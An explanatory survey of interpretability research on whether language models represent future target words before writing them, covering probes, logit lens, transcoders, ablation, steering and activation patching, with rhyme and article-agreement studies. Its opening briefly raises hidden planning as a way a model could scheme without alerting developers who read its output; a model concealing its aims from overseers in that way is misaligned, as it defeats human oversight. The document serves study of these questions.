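# Choosing tasks in which a model's hidden future targets can be checked from outside

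## Hidden future targets and the tools for reading them

A language model is a neural network that writes text in small pieces called tokens, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. But much of what it writes depends on what comes later. A line of verse has to end in a rhyme, for example, and the start of a formula has to fit the terms that follow. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, ask whether a model sometimes selects a later word before it writes the words leading up to it. A target is a later output that a model represents internally before producing it. It may be a word, a token, a chess move or a result, and the visible text may show no sign of it until it appears.

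The question matters for safety because developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading what models write, including the reasoning that many models write out before an answer. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting these developers. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, raise a similar worry about models that pursue unintended goals. A planned rhyme is very different from a concealed aim, but it is far easier to study because researchers can score the result with an outside check, which tests the finished output without looking inside the model. Rhyming dictionaries, software test suites and chess engines can all be used as outside checks.

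### How a model writes one token at a time

A model splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or punctuation marks. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. The vector at a given layer and position in the text is called an activation. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running total at one position the residual stream.

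Two kinds of component add to the vector at each position. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at a single position. Attention moves information forwards between positions, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model uses these to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

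Each run therefore yields one token, but what it computes can still affect a word six places on, because attention makes the activations at earlier positions available to later ones. Suppose the network computes a representation of "sing" at the line break before a new line of verse. This may have little effect on the first word of the line, but attention can carry it to each later position, where it can influence the choice of words and eventually lead the network to produce "sing". The network computes this representation only from the text so far, even though it stands for a word the network has yet to produce.

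A model can also carry information about later tokens without having computed it for them. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", where a model computes something now for use at later positions, from "breadcrumbs", where the information that serves the next token is also informative about later ones. It found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Google's open model Gemma 2, features that serve the next token directly contributed more to predicting tokens further ahead than pre-cached features did. On ordinary text, then, being able to read a future word from a model's internal state is weak evidence that the model prepared for it.

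### Planning and improvisation

In *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the first line of a couplet ends in "a bird's wing", and Gemma 2 9B continues with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Two different processes could have produced that second line.

Under improvisation, the model chooses each word as it comes, including the last. "Sing" fits there because the text is about soaring and joy and the first line ended in "wing". Under planning, a representation of "sing", or at least of the sound *-ing*, is active before the second line begins, and the model writes "where true joy will" partly because those words can lead to it. Either process could produce the same couplet, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which one happened.

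Planning has a forward and a backward part. Forward planning means that an internal representation at an earlier position causes a particular later output. Hanna and Ameisen set a similar condition, but also require the output to come later than the next token. Maar and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any earlier representation that encodes properties of the later word, and require causation only for successful planning. The causal definition is more useful. Hanna and Ameisen observe that if a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its future tokens are easy to predict from its activations, but such a model doesn't have to plan them.

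In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the steps in between so that they lead up to the target. The forward part can occur alone. For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would very likely have written the word in between, "is", whatever the capital was.

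Nainani and colleagues distinguish planning from improvisation by finding a representation that points to a later token, suppressing it, and letting the model continue. They count a case as planning only if the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the target changes, and the target disappears from the output. If suppression works only immediately before the target, they class the case as improvisation. They also keep a "can't say" category for targets that already occur in the prompt and for outputs that collapse into nonsense, where one missing word means little.

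*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents causal evidence for both parts of planning in a large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The evidence comes from a couplet that the model ended with "rabbit". Much of the later work reuses or simplifies the paper's tools.

### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without altering the model. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete 1,000 couplets, stored the activation *h* at the line break, and noted which rhyme word the model went on to write. They then fitted the matrix *W* and the vector *b* in

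p = softmax(Wh + b)

so that *p* gives each token's probability of being that rhyme word, and scored the result on 200 further couplets. This probe is linear, which limits how much work it can do by itself. A more flexible classifier may simply memorise the labels.

A linear probe's results need a baseline. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes got worse with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, they did far better at predicting the rhyme word, which came about eight tokens after the line break. This makes the couplet result hard to attribute to a general property of text, though it could still reflect information that collects at the line break and isn't carried to later tokens.

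The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's own unembedding matrix *U*, as if that layer were the last. Leaving out a normalisation step, the formula is

p = softmax(Uh)

The writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, which shows how GPT-2's predictions change from layer to layer. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an earlier layer gave "oreceptor" before a later one gave the correct "oregressive". The lens works better for next tokens than for distant ones, because *U* translates a vector into the next token. A target stored in some other form may not show up. The lens also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible readings on BLOOM and GPT Neo, and proposes a variant with a learned correction for each layer.

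Sparse autoencoders deal with a different difficulty, which is that one activation mixes many pieces of information. The autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock. It computes

z = f(Eh + b), then h′ = Dz + c

where *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* are learned. Training pushes *h′* towards *h* while keeping most entries of *z* at zero. Each column of *D* is then a feature, a direction that tends to stand for one concept, and the matching entry of *z* gives the feature's strength on the current token, as *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) explains. A transcoder has the same form but a different job. It takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for that step of the computation. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features for each MLP. To label a feature, they looked at the texts on which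 it was most active and at the tokens it made more likely.

These labels are human interpretations, and the set of features is never complete. With 30 million features, Lindsey and colleagues reached a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also cautions that a feature's success in a classifier or a control system does not necessarily establish what the original model computes.

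### Changing activations

Researchers use probes, lenses and features to read activations without changing the model's run. To test whether an activation affects the output, they alter it and see how the output changes.

Ablation removes an activation or a feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. With a transcoder, the researcher changes the feature list from *z* to *z\** and adds D(z\* − z) to the MLP's output. If removing a supposed "sing" feature at the line break doesn't change the line, that is evidence against the feature's supposed role, but it isn't conclusive, because some networks have backup components that become active when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the ablation's effect.

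Steering adds a vector that pushes the model towards or away from a concept. Maar and colleagues built theirs from average activations at the end of a first line:

s = m × (mean of h over lines in the new rhyme − mean of h over lines in the old rhyme)

They used 85 lines for each rhyme, set *m* to 1.5 and added *s* at only one token. When they steered the "wing" couplet towards *-ight*, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The line changed right after "above", several words before the rhyme, as one would expect if the representation of the rhyme also influences the words before it.

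In steering experiments, the position of the intervention matters as much as the model's output. Steering just before the rhyme word can force that word out directly, without a plan, so success there is compatible with improvisation. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested small open models and found 247 combinations of prompt and substitute rhyme where steering had a detectable effect. In all of them, the effect peaked at the last token before the rhyme word, and steering at the line break did not change the rhyme.

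Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with one saved from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this across layers and positions shows which activations carry the difference between the prompts. The prompts share their language, grammar and type of question, so patching mostly leaves those unchanged, whereas ablation would disturb everything the activation carries. To test for a hidden rhyme, the researcher takes two opening lines with different rhymes, patches the activations at the line break, lets the model write the whole next line, and checks its last word.

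The direction of an activation patch determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, disrupting only one changes nothing, and a careless reader may conclude that neither matters. Restoring only one component also has no effect when the behaviour needs both.

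### Present, used, and correct

Evidence about hidden targets bears on three separate questions, and a good answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

| Question | How researchers test it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is information about the target present before the output? | Probes, logit lens, features | Whether the model does anything with it |
| Does the model use that information? | Ablation, steering, patching | Whether the output is right, and whether the result holds on other prompts |
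| Did the output meet the constraint? | Outside check | Whether the model planned or improvised |

An experiment by Hanna and Ameisen shows how much the first two can differ. They gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They then trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model would choose. The probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama-3 8B, where 1 is perfect, and close to 0.6 on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Next, they replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than one case in ten, and usually the animal did not change. Anyone relying on the probes alone would have concluded that the model had a plan, which the patching results did not support.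 However, some of the relevant information may sit at other positions, which this patch would miss.

Negative results call for the same care. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a probe trained to recover the routes that a model had not chosen in a simple symbolic world. The probe scored 0.020, while a baseline given only the text and the model's visible choice scored 0.195. Sion concludes that this probe did not find a representation of those routes, but does not infer that the model lacked one.

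An outside check can answer only the question in the last row. A rhyming dictionary can confirm that "sing" rhymes with "wing", but it can't show whether the model planned the line or improvised it. Researchers still depend on outside checks when they study the model's internals, because a patching experiment needs a rule for deciding whether the new line has taken on the new rhyme. Errors in that rule lead to errors in the measurement. Ma and Rui scored rhymes with the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which does not cover every valid rhyme, and they note that the gaps may lower their probe scores by different amounts for different rhyme families.

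## What a task must provide before a check means anything

An outside check can be reliable and still show nothing about hidden targets. Suppose a researcher gives a model the words "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" and lets it finish the week. Anyone can confirm that "Sunday" is the right last word, and a probe might well predict "Sunday" from the activations at "Wednesday". But a model that adds one day at a time would produce the same list, so neither result shows whether the model planned. A rhyming couplet is a better test, for reasons that also apply to programs, proofs and games.

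### Properties of a usable task

One of Ma and Rui's example prompts is the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", which a model might follow with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". It could also have rhymed on "light", "sight" or "bright". Because the task allows several targets, the model has to choose one, and a researcher can compare the word the activations point to with the word the model writes. If a task has only one acceptable answer, an early representation of that answer may just be a fact the model recalled in response to the prompt, and the researcher may mistake recall for a choice.

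The target should also be absent from the prompt. If "night" were in the first line, the activations would carry it whether or not the model was planning, and attention could copy it into the second. In a programming task, Nainani and colleagues found that suppressing features for the word "for" ruined the model's code, but they did not count this as planning because the prompt already contained "for".

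If the target appears at a predictable place, a researcher can measure how far in advance the model represents it. A rhyme comes at the end of a line, so a researcher can intervene at the start of the line and know that the target is still several words away. In a story, an animal's name may appear at the third word or the thirtieth. A researcher who pools such stories may mistake a representation that forms just before the word for one that formed well in advance.

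Testing for backward planning requires intermediate words that depend on the target. For example, "And hoped that dawn would end the" can lead to "night" but not "bright". If the intermediate words would suit any target, they can stay the same whether or not the model has planned, so a negative result is weak evidence against planning.

The researcher needs to know how often the scoring rule is wrong. Let *t* be the true share of correct outputs, *m* the share of correct outputs that the rule rejects, and *f* the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. The measured share is then

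r = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Suppose a model rhymes 60 per cent of the time, and the rule rejects 10 per cent of good rhymes and accepts 5 per cent of bad ones. The measured rate is then 56 per cent. A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate, but otherwise a difference between two models may come from the rule. The choice of rule can matter more than its errors. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60 per cent of couplets when both the vowel and the final consonants had to match, and about 80 per cent when only the vowel had to match, which accepts pairs such as "craze" and "page".

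A score also means little without a chance level. If four animals are equally common in a set of stories, random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. If foxes appear in 70 of every 100 stories, a probe that always predicts "fox" scores 70 per cent without using the activations.

For interventions, researchers need a matched input, a similar prompt that should lead to a different target, such as an opening line with another rhyme. They can then count only the outputs that take on the other prompt's target. Without a matched input, they might count any change in the output as evidence, even though almost any rough interference with a network changes its output.

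### Studying only the successes

A model may or may not hold a target in advance, and its output may or may not pass the check. The following table shows the four cases, with invented numbers for 100 outputs.

| | Output correct | Output incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target held in advance | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No target held in advance | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model held a target in 40 of the 100 runs. But a researcher who examines only the 60 correct outputs will find a target in 30 of them, and will report that the model plans half the time. In symbols,

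P(held | correct) = P(held) × P(correct | held) / P(correct) = 0.40 × 0.75 / 0.60 = 0.50

The estimate is too high whenever runs with a target succeed more often than runs without one. The researcher has to look at the failures to find out whether they do. In the full table, 75 per cent of runs with a target succeed, compared with 50 per cent of runs without one.

Sampling only successes also hides the ten runs in which the model held a target and still failed. In some of these, the model may have held a suitable target without carrying it out. Hanna and Ameisen report something similar in small Qwen3 models, which could work out that one dog was left and yet wrote "there are 1 dog". The section on chess describes puzzles that a network solves internally but answers incorrectly. In other failed runs, the model may have carried out an unsuitable target. Those runs are especially relevant to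 a search for concealed aims, because a model that pursues the wrong target will often fail a check of whether it did the right thing.

Nainani and colleagues analysed the first 60 programming tasks that Google's Gemma 2 2B solved correctly. Choosing only solved tasks is sensible if the aim is to explain how the model reaches correct answers, but the share of those tasks that showed planning doesn't apply to the tasks the model failed.

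Hanna and Ameisen point out a similar distortion in one of their own results. Using only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, they removed the last word and let the model supply it again. The model gave the original rhyme nearly 100 per cent of the time when it had written the second line freely, and about 60 per cent of the time when they had steered that line towards another rhyme. The higher figure was close to guaranteed, because a model that always takes the most probable token will write the same word again. The difference therefore may not show that the words of the original line led up to its rhyme.

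Failures are hard to include because a target the model drops never appears in the output, so a researcher who takes candidate targets from the finished text cannot find it. For each token, Nainani and colleagues search 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position for features that point to a later token in the output. A search this large will produce some accidental matches. Their suppression test should remove many of these, but it cannot recover abandoned targets, because the search covers only words in the output.

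Researchers can avoid both problems by recording a predicted target before the output exists. They train a probe on one set of prompts and stop adjusting it. They then run the model on a new prompt as far as the line break and write down the probe's top word, say "night", before letting the model write the line. They check separately whether the line rhymes and whether it ends in "night". A line ending in "light" rhymes but contradicts the prediction. The model may have changed its target, or the probe may have been wrong, and an intervention can help distinguish the two. If the researchers had looked for a target only after seeing the line, they would probably have considered only "light" and missed the mismatch.

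### Why a readable future word is weak evidence

Many experiments use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always leads to the same response. In principle, a powerful enough predictor could work out the whole response from the prompt alone. So when a probe predicts a later word from the model's activations, the model may have already computed that word, or the activations may contain only clues that the probe has learned to combine.

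In Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe at "4" can predict "10" by learning the counting rule, even if the model computes "10" only when it gets there. In their Texas sentence, the model may well use an early representation of "Austin", but the word "is" would come before any capital, so the sentence can't be used to test for backward planning.

Early work focused on what researchers could read from a model's activations. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the coming text a single activation carries in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. In their example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the activation at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether that run also produced "New York City". They got the best results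 by replacing the unrelated prompt with ten artificial token vectors trained to bring out the information in the activation.

With this method, the altered run matched GPT-J's own later tokens more than 48 per cent of the time at the best layers. For the token after the next one, a bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, matched 20.1 per cent of the time. The bigram model is an important baseline because Pal and colleagues gave the altered run the tokens in between, so that it already had "New", for example, when it had to produce "York".

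Future Lens sampled only from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Its accuracy in predicting later tokens was 26 per cent where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30 per cent, and 95 per cent where that confidence was above 90 per cent. Although copying an activation is an intervention, Future Lens copied it into a prompt trained for the purpose. The experiment therefore shows that the activation contains usable information about later tokens, but not that GPT-J used that information in the original sentence.

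*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* approached the question through training. Normally, an error at a later token leads to adjustments in the computations at earlier positions, which rewards a model for preparing information in advance. The researchers blocked those adjustments and called the procedure myopic training. A myopic model can still use whatever earlier positions happen to contain, but training doesn't reward it for storing information there for later. They measured the value of preparation as

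myopia gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the normal model

where loss is the average error in prediction.

The first test used an artificial task in which the model received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. The normal model learned to compute each sine as soon as it received the number, before it needed the result. Its scaled error was below 0.1 in every version of the task. The myopic model's error was between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the score for always answering zero. Networks of this type can therefore learn to prepare information when a task demands it.

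Ordinary English required much less preparation. With the smallest GPT-2 architecture, the loss was 3.28 for the normal model, 3.40 for the myopic one and 5.33 for a version that could use only the current token. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier text, although its training did not reward preparing information for later tokens. A probe that reads future words from such a model may be picking up by-products of next-token prediction. In the Pythia family of open models, the gap between the normal and myopic versions grew with size, but the largest model tested had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the result may differ in today's much larger models.

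### Can a prompt contain the plan for a whole response?

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a much broader claim in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes to predict six properties of a response from the activations at the end of the prompt, and took the probes' success as evidence that the model had planned the response.

| Property predicted | Material | Result of guessing |
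|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Everyday instructions | Correlation of 0 |
| Number of reasoning steps | Mathematics problems | Correlation of 0 |
| Which of four animals appears | Short stories | 25 per cent |
| Which of five options the model picks | Common-sense questions | 20 per cent |
| Whether the model answers correctly | Medical and science questions | 50 per cent |
| Whether its verdict on a statement is right | True and false claims | 50 per cent |

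The study used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. For each task, the researchers tried 11 probe sizes on every layer, which makes 352 combinations for a 32-layer model, and reported the test score of the best one. A search this wide favours lucky results unless researchers choose the best combination on separate data. Running the same search on shuffled labels would show how much luck contributes.

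For the instruction-following version of Qwen2-7B, Dong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual length, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0.82 for reasoning steps. When they trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66. The probes for the other four properties also beat guessing, including on new datasets. When the researchers asked models to estimate their own length or name the animal in advance, the models' answers were much less accurate than the probes. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, found that even linear probes could predict total response length in three open models of similar size, across seven datasets.

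A probe may be able to predict the length of a reply or the number of steps in a solution from cues in the prompt, even if the model hasn't planned either. A request for ten tips usually leads to a longer reply than a request for a date, and a problem with many quantities usually takes more steps. Testing on a second dataset doesn't remove cues that both datasets share. The section on formal proofs returns to this problem with predictions of proof length from the text alone. The two tasks about correctness are even harder to interpret, because a model is unlikely to plan a wrong answer to a medical question, and a probe may only detect that the question is difficult.

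Dong and colleagues guarded against one shortcut. If a model has to answer a yes/no question in either French or English, a probe that detects the language can tell "oui" from "yes" without detecting any plan. They therefore told the models to explain before answering, and left out stories that mention an animal in the first two words. These steps keep the first token from revealing the result, but the question can still reveal it. They also enlarged their data by cutting responses off at random points before the animal or answer appeared, and kept each shortened response in the same split as its original. The test data therefore included activations from partway through responses, so the scores don't measure only what was available at the end of the prompt.

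They left the question of whether the models use this information to future work. Hanna and Ameisen's patching experiment on the animal task, described in the previous section, provides the most direct evidence. The patch rarely produced the other prompt's animal, which is the only switch that is evidence that the patch carried a particular target. Even when switches to any different animal are counted, the rate stayed below 30 per cent.

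The stories also left little room for backward planning. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Plenty of animals are small and curious, so the model could write those words before it had chosen a fox. Hanna and Ameisen argue on these grounds that planning is unlikely in this task. Their result is less conclusive for Llama-3 8B, the only model that both teams tested, because patching worked better there than on the other models. It also doesn't settle whether models use early information about the other five properties. Models do use such information in at least some question-answering tasks, where Maar and colleagues could change a later answer, such as "whale", by steering.

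### Controls for probes

Training a probe can create the very link that a researcher hopes to find in the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, whom Ma and Rui cite on the risk of memorised labels, proposed control tasks as a remedy in 2019. The researcher keeps the same activations and the same type of probe, but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. For example, every word may receive a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned the pairing itself. The useful figure is the difference between the two scores, which is called selectivity:

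selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Suppose "fright" ends many of the first lines in a set of couplets, and the model usually ends the second line with "night". A probe at the line break may predict "night" because the activation already contains it, or because the activation contains "fright" and the probe has learned which word tends to follow. As a control, the researcher pairs each first-line rhyme word with an arbitrary word, such as "fright" with "carpet", and trains a new probe on those pairs. If the new probe predicts "carpet" about as well as the original predicted "night", the original result shows only that the activation contains "fright". Ma and Rui's comparison with ordinary text instead tests how far ahead a probe can predict when no rhyme is involved.

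Researchers can also choose a label that the probe can't compute on its own. In the artificial task from *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear relationship. A linear probe can't compute the sine from *x*, so when the probe recovered the sine from an activation, the model must have already computed it.

Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the model uses what the probe finds, and the interventions that test this also need controls. When Hanna and Ameisen altered features that seemed to represent a coming word, they repeated the experiment on equal numbers of randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Removing random features occasionally harmed the model's performance. However, amplifying the features for the coming word improved performance while amplifying random features did not, so the improvement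 is unlikely to have come from disturbing the model in general.

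## Small words that depend on a word still to come

A language model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" will probably write "accountant". But it has to write the article first, and English uses "an" only before a vowel sound. The noun is the target, and the article is an intermediate word that depends on it. Hanna and Ameisen used this pattern to test the Qwen3 models. In each of their tasks, a small grammatical word has to agree with a content word that the model has not yet written.

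| Task | Example prompt | Grammatical word | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English article | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| English verb | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| Spanish article | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") | el | pulpo ("octopus") |
| Chinese measure word | "He saw four farmers with four", in Chinese | 头 ("head") | 牛 ("cattle") |

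Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the correct measure word depends on the noun.

### A check with almost no judgement

In the English tasks, the outside check only compares one word with an expected word, so nobody has to judge whether it is close enough, as they might with a rhyme. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on sound rather than spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university", but a pronouncing dictionary can handle most of these cases.

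Researchers must still judge which noun to expect. A model may be about to write "a bookkeeper", which also fits the description, and a test that accepts only "an", for "accountant", will then mark a suitable article as wrong. To see how often this might happen, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the expected article and let the models continue. Models with more than 4 billion parameters wrote the expected noun over 80 per cent of the time. The figure might be lower without the article, since "an" already rules out "bookkeeper".

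If the model writes both the article and the noun, checking only that they agree does not show that it chose the noun before the article. A model could pick an article at random and then find a noun to match. Such a model would do badly if the researcher fixed the expected noun in advance, because it would have no reason to write "an" for accountants and "a" for dentists.

These tasks test planning over a very short distance. The target begins at the second token after the prompt, so only one word comes between them, and in English there are only two options for that word.

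Before the work on Qwen3, a 2023 post, *We Found an Neuron in GPT-2*, examined how GPT-2 Large predicts "an". The prompt ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", after a matching sentence about a pear tree, and the model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. When the researchers changed "apple" to "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an". They then copied the activations of single neurons from the apple run into the lemon run, and found one neuron in layer 31 that restored half of the difference in scores between "an" and "a". The neuron's output closely matches the model's vector for "an", so it directly raises that word's score.

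The neuron accounts for only the last step, and the post does not explain how the model determines that a vowel is coming. The prompt also contains "apple", whereas Hanna and Ameisen's prompts describe the noun without naming it.

### Scoring each word separately

GPT-2 Large predicts "an" far too rarely. In about 10 million tokens of text, it made "an" its top prediction only 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of bias. The following table compares two imaginary models on 100 prompts, of which 80 call for "a" and 20 for "an".

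| Model | Correct on "a" prompts | Correct on "an" prompts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "a" | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Uses the coming noun, with some errors | 60 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76% |

The model that ignores the noun gets the higher overall score, but its recall is 100 per cent for "a" and zero for "an". The other model's recall is 75 per cent for "a" and 80 per cent for "an". Recall here is the share of prompts calling for a word on which the model writes that word.

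Hanna and Ameisen's article dataset has a similar imbalance. It contains descriptions of 108 professions and 350 objects, and 353 of these 458 prompts require "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would score 77 per cent. The Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did this. Recall for "an" rose steadily in the middle sizes and was above 80 per cent in the 14B model, while recall for "a" was above 80 per cent at every size.

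The verb task has 360 prompts, each containing a subtraction. All the models could write "are" when the answer was more than one. When the answer was one, the two smallest models failed, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the models from 8B upwards made no mistakes. The earlier example of "there are 1 dog" shows that arithmetic was not the problem.

Spanish gave weaker results. The dataset was fairly balanced, with 223 nouns that take "el" and 188 that take "la", but recall for "la" never rose above 60 per cent. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 is less capable outside English and Chinese.

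Training matters as well as size. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions of these models. From 1.7B upwards, the base models had higher recall for "an" but did much worse on "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to training data, because the article task resembles ordinary text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, a focus of instruction training.

### From the noun to the article

Good recall for both articles shows that a model's choice depends on the description, but the model might have learned to go straight from descriptions of this kind to "an" without representing the noun. Hanna and Ameisen therefore searched for features of the coming noun at the last token of the prompt, "is". They accepted a feature if it directly raised the probability of the noun or its opening letters, or if the noun appeared in five of the ten texts on which the feature was most active.

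In a typical case from the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". A model may not use every feature that researchers can read, so Hanna and Ameisen tested the noun features by intervening on them. They set the features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

Removing the features lowered the probability of "an" on prompts that called for it, and boosting them raised that probability sharply. Neither intervention had much effect on prompts that called for "a". This difference makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs information about the noun mainly to choose "an". If so, a correct "a" is very weak evidence of planning, however often a model produces it.

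The noun features might also act directly on the model's output. Boosting the "accountant" feature, for example, would make "an" more likely if the feature's vector happened to resemble the model's output vector for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all the other features at their original values. Removing the noun features then hurt performance less, and boosting them hurt it as often as it helped. Most of the original effect therefore seems to pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

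They also boosted the noun features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against the shortcut, but also suggests the link from noun to article depends on a context that calls for an article.

The 4B and 8B models often failed to write "an", but boosting worked on them too. They had many active noun features when they succeeded and far fewer when they failed. The two smallest models had few in either case, and the 14B model had many in both. Hanna and Ameisen call the mechanism in the 4B and 8B models nascent. Since boosting can repair many of the errors, the connection from noun to article seems to exist already, and these models probably fail because they don't activate the noun features strongly or often enough.

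Chinese measure words are a harder test because there are many to choose from. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, then suppressed the noun features of one sentence and added those of another. The smallest model switched to the other sentence's measure word in about 20 per cent of cases, and larger models did so in up to 52 per cent. With later features held fixed, the effect was about half as large. The shortcut may therefore matter more here, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. The test also used only ten sentences, some of which allow more than one measure word.

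### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues studied the same dependence in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using steering instead of a search for features. They paired nouns that take "an" with nouns that take "a", such as "elephant" and "whale", and steered in both directions, which gave 20 ordered pairs. For each noun, they used 13 questions to build the steering vector and five for testing. For each pair, they also used seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

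They added the vector at only one token, either the question mark or the token just before or after it. For each model, they reported the best combination of position and layer. The last word of the question usually worked best, although the question mark was better for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions. All three positions come before the answer, so the intervention could affect both the article and the noun.

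In every model, steering shifted the articles in the expected direction. When the researchers steered from "elephant" towards "whale", for example, models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. The new noun also became more frequent. But when a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than a question about the other noun would have. Maar and colleagues think information about the answer may be spread across several positions.

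The shift in articles doesn't by itself show that the noun caused it. The steering vector comes from two sets of questions, one that models normally answer with "an" and one that they normally answer with "a", so it may push the model towards the article as well as the noun. Maar and colleagues also report the frequencies of nouns and articles separately, so we can't tell how often both changed in the same answer. Their noun check is slightly loose too, because it accepts any answer that contains the noun's letters, so "a bowl" would count as a match for "owl".

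### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

A sceptic could argue that writing "an" before "accountant" is no more planning than writing the first token of "Colosseum" before the second. If the model has learned "an accountant" as one long word, "an" is only its first piece, and the noun features may represent the whole phrase.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that their verb task gives similar results, and that "is 1" in "there is 1 dog left" is a much less plausible unit. Removing and boosting the features for "1" changed the probability of "is" in the same way that removing and boosting the noun features changed the probability of "an". The reply is reasonable, but the evidence is less clear-cut than for articles, because features for the coming number were common only for small numbers and more of the effect remained when later features were held fixed.

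The article task also provides some evidence against the objection. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". A model that stored the phrase only as a unit should rarely do this.

Maar and colleagues ran their own small verb experiment on Gemma 3 27B, with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" At the question mark, they steered the model between answers of one and three.

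| Original answer | Verb changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, steered towards 3 | 52.8% | 0% |
| 3, steered towards 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

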